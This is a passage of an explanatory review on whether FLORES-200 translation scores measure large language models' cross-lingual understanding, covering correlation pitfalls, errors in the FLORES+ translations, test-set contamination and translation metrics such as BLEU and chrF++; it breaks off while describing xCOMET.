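# FLORES-200 translation quality as a proxy for cross-lingual understanding in large language models

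## The question and the terms it needs

FLORES-200 is a collection of about 3,000 sentences that professional translators translated from English into some 200 languages. It is a parallel corpus, which means that each sentence appears in every language with the same meaning, and its creators built it to test machine translation. Other researchers have since proposed using it to judge how well a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) understands a language, based on how well the model translates the sentences. Translation quality would then be a proxy, which is a measure that stands in for one that is harder to take.

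### The shortage of tests

Most languages have no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions with known answers. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 30 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have comprehensive benchmarks that were not machine-translated. That count includes only languages that the main benchmarks have in common, so it leaves out many that appear in only some tests.

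*The BELEBELE Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reading test in 122 language variants, because the popular tests of question answering, inference and summarisation together covered only around 30 languages. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 benchmarks and found 219 languages with at least one test. Many of these languages appear in only one dataset, so any faults in that dataset would not show up elsewhere. The audit's headline figure for such languages is 36%, but its count of 48 out of 219 comes to 22%.

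The range of tasks is also narrow for low-resource languages. Researchers often grade languages by resource level, from class 0, with almost no digital text for training models, to class 5, with the most. In the audit, the ten class 5 languages had tests for a median of 14 of the 15 kinds of task. The 160 low-resource languages, those in classes 0 to 2, typically had tests for one to three. For class 0, translation makes up 29% of all evaluation, more than any other task, while coding and safety make up about 1% each.

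*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) covers over 2,600 languages, with questions drawn from an atlas of grammatical features. The questions test facts about a language, and a model may correctly answer where a language puts its verbs without being able to understand a sentence in it.

The shortage is partly due to cost. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 and estimated that the benchmarks in them had cost more than $11 million, assuming ten cents per example. English was still the most frequent language, although the survey excluded English-only benchmarks. Human translators produced 13% of the benchmarks, and 61% were not translations. Uppadhyay and colleagues, by contrast, found that 56% of their entries were translations from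 English. The figures probably differ because Uppadhyay and colleagues made a separate entry for each language in a dataset, and translated tests tend to cover many languages.

Asking models which languages they support does not help much. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, put this question to five recent models in 20 different phrasings. Llama 4 Maverick listed anywhere from 1 to 183 languages depending on the phrasing. It could write a recognisable sentence in 134 of them, but English was the only language it listed for all 20 phrasings. When the same five models were given tasks in 203 languages, they seldom refused, and when they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer.

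### The parts of cross-lingual understanding

Cross-lingual understanding is a model's ability to grasp text in many languages and to use in one language what it learned in another. It has four parts:

- Comprehending a language. A model reads a passage in Bambara about how insects fold back their wings, and picks the right one of four answers.
- Producing a language. A model that needs the Marathi word for "cat" writes that word, and not the Hindi or English one.
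- Reasoning in a language. A model solves a sum about oranges set in Swahili and remembers to leave out the bad one.
- Carrying knowledge from one language to another. A model that learned from German web pages who dubs Brad Pitt's voice in German films can answer the same question in Korean.

An ordinary test score mixes these parts, so separating them takes a special design. To isolate comprehension, da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, changed only the language of the passage. The question stayed the same, and the models always answered in English. Across five models and 16 target languages, answers scored about 17% lower than when the passage was in English. The drop tended to be larger for languages with fewer resources, but there were exceptions. For example, scores fell less for Swahili than for Portuguese.

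Production can fail after comprehension has succeeded. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, gave two mid-sized models single words to translate and read off the candidate answers in the models' intermediate layers. Often these layers contained the right concept, expressed in English or another well-resourced language, but the final layers failed to turn it into the target language. These failures made up more than half of errors for 65% of language pairs in one model and 78% in the other. When the input was Telugu, one of the models rarely reached the right concept, which is a failure of comprehension.

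Weak comprehension can also look like weak reasoning. The orange example comes from *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). A small model, Qwen3-4B, overlooked the bad orange in the Swahili text and got the sum wrong. On a set of easier mathematics problems, it scored 29% in Swahili. With a correct English translation placed at the start of its working, it scored 88%. So it could do most of the mathematics but had misread the questions.

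*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models transfer knowledge between languages. Its questions come from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, and each is asked in all 12. When GPT-4o answered a question correctly in its original language, it also did so in another language 67% of the time, the highest rate among eight models in early 2025.

Translation mainly requires a model to understand the source language and write the target language. Translating from English into Yoruba requires understanding English and writing Yoruba, while the reverse requires understanding Yoruba. Issaka and colleagues tested only translation out of English, so their scores are direct evidence of how well models write a language but only indirect evidence of how well they read it.

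### Three claims about translation scores

People who call translation a good proxy may mean any of these:

- For one model, translation scores show which languages it handles well.
- For one language, translation scores show which model is better.
- Translation scores can replace other benchmarks.

A company that wants to know whether its chatbot will serve Hausa speakers as well as French speakers relies on the claim about languages. A clinic in Kano choosing between two chatbots for Hausa relies on the claim about models. Someone who proposes to stop building reading or mathematics tests for Hausa relies on the claim about replacement.

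The evidence for all three is usually a correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. The invented scores below are for two models, A and B, on a translation test and a reading test in five languages.

| Language | A: translation | A: reading | B: translation | B: reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 32 | 25 | 27 |
| 3 | 30 | 34 | 35 | 29 |
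| 4 | 40 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 50 | 94 | 55 | 89 |

Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. With x for translation, y for reading, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, the formula is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Model A averages 30 in translation and 48 in reading. In language 1, it scores 20 below its translation average and 18 below its reading average, and the product of these two deviations is 360. The products for all five languages add up to 1,460. The denominator of the formula is about 1,702, so r is 0.86. It is below 1 because reading scores barely improve over the first three languages and then rise sharply.

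Spearman correlation, written ρ, replaces each score with its rank and applies Pearson's formula to the ranks, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Model A's languages are in the same order on both tests, so ρ is exactly 1. If languages 2 and 3 swapped their reading scores, ρ would drop to 0.9, while r would drop only from 0.86 to 0.85. Spearman suits questions about how languages or models rank, while Pearson suits predicting one score from the other with a straight line.

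Model B has the same r and ρ as model A, since adding or subtracting a fixed amount changes neither. Within each model, then, translation is a good guide to which languages the model reads well. But B translates better than A in all five languages and reads worse in all five, so choosing between them by translation quality would select the worse reader in every language. The claim about languages can therefore have strong evidence even when the claim about models fails completely.

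Pooling all ten pairs of scores hides the problem and still gives an r of 0.82, because the languages differ so much more than the models do. Kang and colleagues also pooled their scores, across ten languages and five models, and report an r of 0.951 between the quality of translation into English and success at mathematics. They expressed each mathematics score as a share of the model's score in its best language, which removes most of the difference in strength between models. The figure is good evidence about languages but little help in choosing a model.

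### What evidence each claim needs

Testing the claim about languages requires taking one model at a time and comparing its translation and benchmark scores across as many languages as possible. Issaka and colleagues did this for 14 models and mostly found strong correlations.

Testing the claim about models requires the reverse, comparing many models' scores in one language at a time. Wu and colleagues did this for 30 models in Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian, using eight benchmarks, none of which tested translation. In each language, they compared the models' ranking on each benchmark with their ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. For a set of mathematics problems, ρ was between 0.71 and 0.86. For XQuAD, a well-known test of question answering, it was between 0.11 and 0.30 in the four languages for which they give a figure. A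 respected benchmark can thus be a poor guide to which model people prefer, so translation needs the same check. That check would have to include low-resource languages, since those are the ones that need a proxy.

Issaka and colleagues considered analyzing each language separately but judged it infeasible in many settings because the benchmarks share too few languages. That seems less of an obstacle when comparing FLORES-200 with only one other benchmark, such as Belebele. The two had 115 languages in common in the study's data, and one could compare the 14 models within each of those languages without a third test. Such a comparison would be a start, though 14 models is a small sample.

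The claim that translation scores can replace a benchmark needs the most evidence. Even when the correlation is high, predictions for single languages can be far off. For example, the straight line that best fits model A's scores predicts a reading score of 48 in language 3, where the true score is 34. To justify dropping a benchmark, one would have to predict its results in languages not used to fit the line, and count how often a language that passes on translation would fail on the benchmark. Each benchmark to be dropped would need its own test, because predicting reading scores well does not show that translation scores also predict mathematics scores.

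Issaka and colleagues recommend translation-first screening, in which evaluators test translation in many languages and run other benchmarks only where needed. They do not make this stronger claim, but their recommendation still depends on the rate of false passes, because a language that passes the screen may get no further test.

### What makes a proxy valid

Correlation is only part of the case for a proxy. Social scientists call an ability such as understanding Yoruba a construct, meaning that nobody can measure it directly, as they can height (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). Testers have to infer it from scores, and construct validity is the extent to which the scores support that inference. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on benchmarks, warns that where construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant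 or even misleading.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence that count. Applied to translation, they come to this:

- Content validity: the test covers the whole construct and not just the part that is easy to measure. Translating a sentence exercises comprehension and production. It demands little reasoning, and it seldom demands a fact that the model learned in some other language.
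- Criterion validity: the scores agree with an outcome outside the test, such as whether Yoruba speakers get correct answers to their own questions.
- Convergent validity: the scores agree with other measures of the same thing, such as reading tests in Yoruba.
- Discriminant validity: the scores do not agree equally well with measures of something else. If translation scores followed the sheer amount of Yoruba text on the web as closely as they followed reading scores, it would be hard to say which of the two they measured.

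A test score can also vary because of something other than the ability being tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this construct-irrelevant variance and pairs it with construct underrepresentation, where a test captures only part of the ability. For FLORES-200, an obvious possible source of construct-irrelevant variance is contamination, the presence of the test sentences in a model's training data. A model that has memorised the Yoruba sentences will translate them well whether or not it understands Yoruba.

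Issaka and colleagues report correlations that are convergent evidence but leave the discriminant question open. They name shared training data as one possible reason why good translation and good benchmark results go together.

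## The FLORES-200 test set and its faults

FLORES-200 scores can show how well a model handles a language only if the sentences are correct and the model has not already seen them. Both conditions fail in some cases, partly because of how researchers built the set.

### Choosing and translating the sentences

FLORES-200 takes its sentences from an earlier set, FLORES-101. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes how ten people at Facebook's research lab picked 3,001 sentences from 842 English articles. About a third each come from Wikinews, a news site; Wikijunior, which has non-fiction for children up to 12; and Wikivoyage, a travel guide. The team usually took three to five sentences in a row from an article. The sentences average 21 words. About half (1,529) are about travel and only 67 are about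 health, so a clinic choosing a chatbot by its FLORES-200 scores would learn little about how it handles medical Hausa.

FLORES-200 divides its sentences into three splits. Anyone can download "dev" (997 sentences) and "devtest" (1,012 sentences), but the creators kept "test" (992 sentences) hidden behind an evaluation server.

For FLORES-101, each language went through the same steps:

1. A translation company translated the sentences, and other translators at the company edited them.
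2. Software checked the results, for example for sentences in the wrong language or of a suspicious length. It also compared them with the output of public translation engines. If more than 10% of a language's sentences looked like copies of that output, the company had to translate again.
3. A second company counted the errors, graded their severity and gave the language a quality score from 0 to 100.
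4. If the score was below 90, the sentences went back to the first company.

The biggest problem the software found was copying from translation engines, which the guidelines forbade. Forty-five languages needed retranslation, and several others stayed out of the set because they never reached a quality score of 90.

*No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced FLORES-200, doubled the coverage to 204 language varieties. Many of the new languages have no settled spelling or vocabulary, so translators and reviewers first agreed on conventions such as script and the use of borrowed words. All the translators for a language then translated the same 200 sentences and received feedback before starting the full set. Reviewers then scored a 20% sample of the finished translation, and the passing score was again 90. Of 73 languages that went through this longer process, ten needed retranslation.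 Qualified reviewers were hard to find for many languages, and the project sometimes accepted people with a more general language degree, or with no language degree but long commercial experience.

Eight of the 204 varieties are not direct translations from English. Translators produced four Arabic varieties by adapting the Standard Arabic text, and four other entries by converting an existing translation into another script. Reviewers checked some of the Arabic adaptations using only a 10% sample and a list of terms, and others using only the list. Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, relay user complaints that four Arabic varieties, three of them adaptations, are almost identical to Standard Arabic. Users also reported Mandarin text in the Cantonese translations. A correlation of scores across languages would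 count these varieties as separate data points, although they add little independent evidence.

### FLORES+

The Open Language Data Initiative (OLDI), a community of researchers, maintains the set under the name FLORES+ and continues to expand it, accepting new translations and corrections from speakers. OLDI says the set covers "over 200 languages". Dale, Burchell and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task*, report eight additions in the 2024 round and list 13 more, which brings the original 204 varieties to about 225. The additions include Tuvan, Chuvash, Nko and two varieties of Ladin, a language of northern Italy. Southern Uzbek has only the dev split so far.

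The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, 2026) is again inviting new languages and corrections. It generally forbids contributors to use machine translations, even for reference, because a test containing machine output would favour the system that produced it.

Corrections change the sentences, so two studies may use different versions of the test data for the same language under nearly the same name. Their scores for that language are then not strictly comparable.

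### What follows from English originals

Nearly every text in the set was first written in English, so when a model translates from Yoruba into English, its input is usually Yoruba that was itself translated from English. Such text tends to follow the wording of the original too closely, a trait that linguists call translationese. Goyal and colleagues knew of the problem but expected its effect to be marginal for low-resource languages, where the systems of 2021 still made many severe mistakes. They also thought the problem was worth accepting in order to test any pair of languages, such as Xhosa and Zulu. The first argument gets weaker as models improve, because small differences in wording then account for more of the gap between good scores and better ones.

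When a model translates out of English, its input is natural, but translationese affects the reference translation, the human version its output is compared with. According to Dale and colleagues, a revision of the Norwegian Bokmål set changed two thirds of the sentences, removing English turns of phrase, word-by-word translations and grammatical errors. The new version was harder for translation systems, apparently because translations that stayed close to the English had scored better against the old one.

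The English originals also determine what the sentences are about. To test how much this matters, Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivar*, took 200 FLORES dev sentences with at least two names in them. They had GPT-5.5 replace the people, places and organisations with local ones for 27 combinations of language and country, keeping the sentence structure. For each combination, one person who knew both the language and the country corrected the result. Thirty-two models then translated the original and adapted versions into English, and the researchers compared their BLEU scores. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference.

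For Chinese, the versions set in the United States scored 0.9 points above the FLORES originals on average, while those set in China scored 1.5 points below and those set in Singapore 4.3 below. A Chinese speaker who checked the output of ten models found 277 errors in the China versions and 199 in the American ones. Of the 277, 54 were errors in spelling Chinese names with Latin letters, which the American versions do not require. So a test built on English articles can overstate how well a model translates Chinese text on subjects that people in China write about. But Malagasy sentences about Madagascar scored 2.5 points higher than the originals, so the pattern does not hold for every language.

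The 32 models ranked in nearly the same order on the two versions, with a Spearman correlation between 0.93 and 0.99 in each language. Anglophone content therefore seems to matter less for choosing a model than for judging how well a model will serve the speakers of a language. The test covered only translation into English.

### Errors in the translations

Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, checked whether FLORES+ meets its own quality threshold of 90. For each of four languages (Asante Twi, Japanese, South Azerbaijani and Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar), one native speaker compared the first 50 dev sentences with the English and marked errors as minor, major or critical. A critical error distorts the meaning so badly that the sentence is unusable. The researchers stopped at 50 because the sentences were so technical that checking and correcting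 them took too long.

Goyal and colleagues had not published the formula for their quality score, so Taguchi and colleagues devised one. A correct sentence earns 3 points, one with minor errors 2, one with major errors 1 and one with critical errors 0, and the score is the share of possible points earned:

score = (3 × correct + 2 × minor + 1 × major) / (3 × all sentences)

A second score deducts points for each error and divides the total deduction by the number of words, so an error lowers the score less in a longer text.

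| Language | Correct, of 50 | With critical errors | Score by sentence | Score by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 | 83 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70 | 94 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 | 86 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40 | 71 |

The four languages may have met the original standard despite their sentence scores, since the original formula may have been more lenient. Under the new formula, a language scores below 90 if more than 30% of its sentences have even a minor error, so Japanese, with errors in 32% of its sentences, could not have passed. By the word-based score, Twi passes and two of the others come fairly close.

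The counts of correct sentences depend on the annotator, though not on the formula. In South Azerbaijani, the annotator found spelling errors in 29 sentences, mainly objecting to a missing invisible character that keeps certain letters from joining. Writers of the language differ on such points, so a second annotator might have passed many of these sentences.

The Jinghpaw result is harder to dismiss, because the annotator found mistranslations in 22 of the 50 sentences and missing information in 20. In one English sentence, police who must balance the right to protest with the traffic building up ask protesters to move back on to the pavement. In the Jinghpaw version, translated back into English, the police tell people to move sideways and "organize the houses that blocked the way". A model that translated the English correctly would score badly against this reference.

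Some faults come from the choice of sentences. The annotator knew of no accepted Jinghpaw word for a net point in tennis or a pit stop in motor racing. Jinghpaw also has no native word for spring, because the region does not have four seasons. A model could fail on such sentences and still understand everyday Jinghpaw.

Reviews of other languages found fewer errors in some and more in others. Abdulmumin and colleagues had native speakers, mostly volunteer students and researchers, correct both public splits for Hausa, Northern Sotho and isiZulu, and the devtest split for Xitsonga.

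| Language | Dev sentences changed | Devtest sentences changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 63% | 7% |
| isiZulu | 19% | 22% |
| Xitsonga | not given | 8% |
| Northern Sotho | 7% | 6% |

In Hausa, many sentences were unclear or incoherent, and several wrong word choices matched those of Google Translate. The reviewers suspected that a machine had produced a significant part of the text, although they found few exact matches. The Hausa version translated the name of the organisation Planned Parenthood as words for "parents" and "planned", and the isiZulu version translated the London street name Whitehall word for word. Abdulmumin and colleagues do not explain why Hausa needed so many more changes in one split than in the other.

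FLORES+ now includes these corrections and a revision of Standard Moroccan Tamazight that, according to Dale and colleagues, changed 36% of the sentences. Models scored higher on the corrected Tamazight, but the corrected Norwegian was harder for them. Faulty references can thus make a model look worse or better than it is.

How much these errors matter depends on how the scores are used. When models are ranked in one language, they all face the same faulty references, so the errors mostly make the ranking less precise. They favour particular models only where the reference is itself machine output, as some of the Hausa may be. The errors do more harm in comparisons between languages, because a model's low score in Jinghpaw, for example, could be due to either the model or the reference. If references are worse in low-resource languages, where models also tend to be weaker, they exaggerate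 the gap between languages. There are too few reviews so far to tell whether they are worse, and Norwegian, which is far from low-resource, needed many more changes than Northern Sotho.

Errors can also make translation look like a better proxy than it is. The reading test Belebele takes its passages from FLORES-200, so a bad Jinghpaw passage can lower a model's scores on both tests, making the scores agree more closely than they would if the tests were independent.

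### A training experiment in Jinghpaw

Taguchi and colleagues went on to ask whether FLORES+ would pick out the better of two Jinghpaw translation models. They started from NLLB-1.3B, a translation model from the project that created FLORES-200, and trained it further on about 38,000 sentence pairs from folk tales and other spoken narratives. In some runs they added example sentences from a dictionary. They then tested the models on narratives that they had held back, on FLORES+ and on 222 sentences of dialogue from a Jinghpaw reader. The BLEU scores for translation into English were:

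| Further training | Narratives | FLORES+ | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.29 | 13.95 | 16.66 |
| Narratives | 12.95 | 5.48 | 18.09 |
| Narratives and dictionary | 12.95 | 5.41 | 23.49 |

The original model scores far higher than the retrained ones on FLORES+ but lower on the other two tests. The same happened in the other direction, into Jinghpaw, where training on narratives lowered the FLORES+ score from 10.97 to 2.26 but raised the dialogue score from 16.95 to 24.41.

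The gain on narratives is unsurprising because the training and test sentences come from the same collection. The gain on dialogue is better evidence because the dialogue comes from a different book. Someone choosing a model for everyday Jinghpaw by its FLORES+ score would have picked the wrong one. In this case, translation scores didn't show which model was better even at translation, though the evidence covers only one language and a few hundred lines of dialogue.

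The bad Jinghpaw in FLORES+ probably explains only part of the drop. For translation into English, the references are the original English sentences, which are sound, and the retrained model still lost more than eight points. Training on folk tales may have made the model worse at translating news and travel writing. In that case, the low FLORES+ score would be accurate for that kind of text, but not a good measure of Jinghpaw translation in general.

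### Names

About two thirds of the dev sentences contain a name. Taguchi and colleagues suspected that a system could earn points just by copying names from the English. To test this, they made dummy translations, each containing the names in a sentence followed by the word "dummy" 50 times. The padding avoided the penalty BLEU applies to short translations. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, the dummy translations averaged 0.29 BLEU, which the researchers call non-trivial.

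Dummy translations that copied only the names scored 0.29 BLEU, which is practically nothing because the researchers' appendix uses the usual scale of 0 to 100. The same score would be alarming on a scale of 0 to 1. Even 0.29 may overstate the matches, because the software gives a little credit for longer word sequences when none match.

Names affect the score once the rest of the translation is right. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced every name in the input sentences and left the references unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B, which has no reported training on FLORES, then lost about 10 BLEU points on average across pairs of six widely spoken languages. Its best scores on the original sentences were only between 30 and 40. Some of the loss came from word sequences that include both a name and neighbouring words, and some may have come from changes in grammar around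 the new names. Even so, knowing how a language spells foreign names gives a model a real advantage on FLORES, though it is only a small part of understanding the language.

### Test sentences in the training data

The clearest case of contamination is BLOOMZ, a multilingual model from 2023. Its developers included FLORES in the data for instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from worked examples to carry out requests. Tan and colleagues had BLOOMZ and Llama translate the dev sentences between all pairs of 15 languages. BLOOMZ scored between 40 and 90 BLEU when translating into eight of them, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. On two other test sets, its scores from English into those three languages were close to zero, so it could hardly translate into them beyond reproducing the FLORES sentences.

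The contamination affected more than the languages BLOOMZ had learned. BLOOMZ had no training in Ewe or Maori, yet it scored above 10 BLEU when translating from them into a few other languages, which was better than Llama. The researchers attribute this to memorised sentences in the target language, which a partly familiar input can trigger. Rewording the input did not reliably prevent this recall. When the researchers gave BLOOMZ English or French sentences that Llama had translated from Portuguese, it still scored above 60 BLEU into Tamil.

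To see how such contamination spreads, Tan and colleagues trained Llama to translate FLORES sentences between English and ten other languages until it had memorised many of them. Its BLEU scores then rose by up to 16 points on language pairs that were not in this training, such as French and Tamil. But scores from COMET, a model that measures similarity in meaning, fell for most pairs. BLEU rose because Llama reproduced some sentences perfectly, while COMET probably fell because Llama translated the other sentences worse. A high BLEU score with a low COMET score is therefore a reason to check a model for contamination.

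The researchers deliberately made this training extreme. Accidental contamination usually happens earlier, when a developer collects trillions of words from the web that include some test sentences. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, studied that situation by training models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They removed the test sentences they found in the data, trained a clean model, and then continued training copies of it with test sentences from the WMT 2023 translation competition mixed in. For each model size, they tried 42 variants, changing how many copies of a sentence they included, when the copies appeared in training, and whether they were in both languages or only one.

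Training on test sentences paired with their translations raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on those sentences by up to 30 BLEU, and the smaller model's by up to about 9. To check whether the models had become better at translation in general, the researchers also tested them on the WMT 2024 sentences, which were held out of training. Scores rose by up to 26 points more on the contaminated set than on the WMT 2024 set. Including the test sentences in only one of the two languages had small and inconsistent effects. Scattering test sentences through the training data inflated the final scores more than placing them in a single block, and accidental contamination is more likely to be scattered.

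The finding about single languages need not conflict with the BLOOMZ case, where memorised sentences in the target language inflated its scores. BLOOMZ learned those sentences as translations, in a stage of training that rewards translation. A Tamil sentence alone on a web page helps a model much less.

This difference matters for FLORES because its English sentences come from public websites. Before training, Kocyigit and colleagues searched their data for FLORES sentences in Wolof, Yoruba and Acehnese, a language of Indonesia. They removed 900 of 3,036 test items because either the English sentence or its translation already appeared in the data. The matches may well be the same 300 English sentences, counted once for each of the three languages. If so, nearly a third of the English originals were already in ordinary web data, though this is the least harmful form of contamination.

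The effect of contamination also depends on the language. In languages almost absent from the training data, it made no measurable difference because the models could not use the test sentences. Among languages with enough training text, contamination inflated scores more where the clean model translated badly. It may therefore raise scores most in languages that a model has partly learned but still translates poorly. In translation-first screening, a false pass is most likely and most harmful in those languages.

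Even a partial leak of a test set can inflate scores. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) simulated such leaks in a test of translation from ancient Egyptian. When 32% of the sentences were contaminated, BLEU rose from 40.2 to 46.5, a gain that could easily change the ranking of two models.

The best evidence on whether recent models have memorised FLORES comes from Chen and colleagues, who changed the names and places in its sentences. A model that has memorised the originals should do worse on the changed versions. For most of the 32 models, the average score moved by less than about 2 BLEU, but two fell much further, Aya Expanse 8B by 8.9 points and Seed-X-PPO-7B, a translation model, by 9.7.

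The researchers then checked whether translations of the new sentences contained words from the old references, which would suggest that a model had memorised the text. The two models produced hardly more of these words than the others, so there is no direct evidence of this. They may instead have adapted to the style and sentence structure of FLORES. A manual check of Chinese supports this for Seed-X. It made 21 errors on the sentences set in China, as many as Qwen3.5-9B, but scored 41.9 BLEU to Qwen's 37.3. So part of its lead on FLORES seems to come from something other than accuracy. It is still a strong translator, with one of the highest scores on the relocated sentences.

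All 32 models had publicly available weights. Outsiders could run the same comparison on closed models such as GPT or Claude, since it requires only their translations. Until someone does, a high FLORES score from a closed model is hard to interpret, because the public knows little about its training data.

### Newer test sets

Newer test sets address some of these faults. WMT24++ has longer and more varied texts. Dale and colleagues describe it as 998 English passages, each about a paragraph long, with translations into 54 languages. The passages come from literature, news, social media and transcribed speech. A model must track who is speaking or what a pronoun refers to across several sentences, and must translate informal language, which FLORES mostly lacks. Professional translators have since added six varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland, by translating the German version.

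But WMT24++ is still translated from English, as is NTREX-128, a collection of news translations from 2022. BOUQuET, from 2025, contains original texts in eight languages and their translations into others, so a model that translates into English can be tested on source text that is not itself a translation. Chen and colleagues consider this an improvement but point out that one language may be spoken in several countries. Spanish text from Spain, for example, does not test whether a model knows the institutions and place names of Peru.

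Some tests don't use parallel texts. Since 2019, the main WMT competition has used texts written in the source language rather than translated into it. The Czech and German tests therefore contain different sentences, and a lower score in one may only mean that its sentences were harder. This seriously weakens comparisons between languages, but it matters less when comparing models in one language, because they all translate the same text.

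New sentences also reduce contamination, but only until they enter training data, and WMT24++ is already public. A hidden split stays uncontaminated longer. FLORES has had one since 2021, but the studies that found the faults described here used the public splits, which are easier to work with.

For many languages, researchers have no alternative to FLORES. When de Gibert and de Gibert (2026) compared translation systems for Esperanto in *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, FLORES+ was the only translation benchmark that included the language. They used it but warned that its English originals might bias the results. They also had people rank the systems' translations of 100 sentences in each direction between Spanish and Esperanto, and the system people ranked best also had the best scores.

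## How a translation becomes a score

A translation score depends on the prompt, the direction of translation and the metric, the method that turns a translation into a number. Changing any of these can lead to a different conclusion about a model. Some metrics also work much better in some languages than in others.

### The prompt and the direction

Issaka and colleagues gave every model the same short prompt, which contained the English sentence and asked for only its translation into a named language. They gave no example translations and switched off the modes in which some models reason before answering. The models chose their words partly at random, as their developers recommend, so a second run would give slightly different translations, but these differences mostly average out over many sentences. Using only one prompt is a bigger limitation, since a model that adds a comment despite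 the instruction loses points even if its translation is good.

All the translations were from English, which mainly tests whether a model can write in the other language. Translation into English mainly tests comprehension and is closer to Belebele, where models write nothing in the language being tested. A chatbot that answers questions in Bambara, a language of Mali, needs both abilities.

The direction of translation also affects how comparable the scores are. When models translate out of English, the metric compares each output with a reference in the target language, such as Czech or Bambara. When they translate into English, it compares the outputs for all source languages with the same English references, so a score of 30 for Czech and 15 for Bambara are on roughly the same scale. Faulty translations in the dataset also matter less in this direction, although they become the input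 instead of the reference.

Evaluators can test both abilities by running both directions, but they should report the scores separately because an average could hide that a model reads a language well but cannot write it.

### Counting shared words and characters

Lexical metrics count what a translation has in common with the reference. The best known is BLEU:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

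Here p₁ is the share of words in the translation that also appear in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the shares for sequences of two, three and four words. BP is a penalty for short translations. It is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the translation.

Suppose the reference is "the clinic opens at nine on Monday". One model writes "the clinic opens at ten on Monday", which is wrong. Another writes "the clinic opens on Monday at nine", which is right. Leaving out punctuation, the matches are:

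| Translation | Words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "... at ten on Monday" | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 48.9 | 75.8 |
| "... on Monday at nine" | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 80.4 |

For the wrong translation, 6/7 × 4/6 × 2/5 × 1/4 is 0.057, and the fourth root of that is 0.489. The right translation has no four-word sequence in common with the reference, so its product is zero. Software often avoids a zero by counting half a match where there is none, which would raise the score to 35.9, still well below the wrong translation's. BLEU works better on a whole test set, because the software adds up the matches from all sentences before calculating the shares.

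BLEU also requires text to be divided into words, which is a problem for languages such as Thai and Lao that do not put spaces between them. The FLORES-101 paper therefore introduced spBLEU, which applies the same formula after a program splits the text of every language into pieces from one shared vocabulary of about 256,000 words and parts of words.

The metric chrF++ mostly counts characters:

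chrF++ = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

P is precision, the share of the translation's sequences that appear in the reference, and R is recall, the share of the reference's sequences that appear in the translation. Both are averages over eight kinds of sequence: one to six characters (ignoring spaces) and one or two words. The formula gives recall more weight than precision, so leaving something out lowers the score more than adding something.

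For the translation with the wrong time, P is 0.777 and R is 0.754, which gives a score of 75.8. For the correct one, both are 0.804, which gives 80.4. chrF++ ranks the correct translation higher, but by less than five points. The other still gets a high score, even though it would send patients to the clinic at the wrong time, because chrF++ counts overlap regardless of which words matter most.

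### Scores from trained models

Developers try to solve this with neural metrics, which learn from human ratings. They start with a language model already trained on text in many languages, and train it further to predict the ratings people gave to translations. WMT, the yearly translation conference, has collected two kinds of rating. In a direct assessment, a person scores a translation from 0 to 100. In an error annotation, a professional translator marks each error and its severity, which takes longer but gives more reliable scores.

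| | xCOMET | MetricX-24 | SSA-COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | XLM-R XL or XXL | mT5-XXL | AfroXLMR-76L |
| Direct assessments | About 1 million, 36 language pairs | Nearly 50 language pairs | WMT ratings, plus about 50,000 for 12 African language pairs |
| Error annotations | 176,000, 14 language pairs | 4 language pairs | None used as scores |
| Best score | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three can take the source sentence, the translation and the reference as input, and each has a version or setting that works without the reference.

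Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, trained one model to do two jobs: give the translation a score, and label each piece of it as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. The model goes over the translation three times, once with the source, once with the reference and once with both. The final score is a weighted sum:

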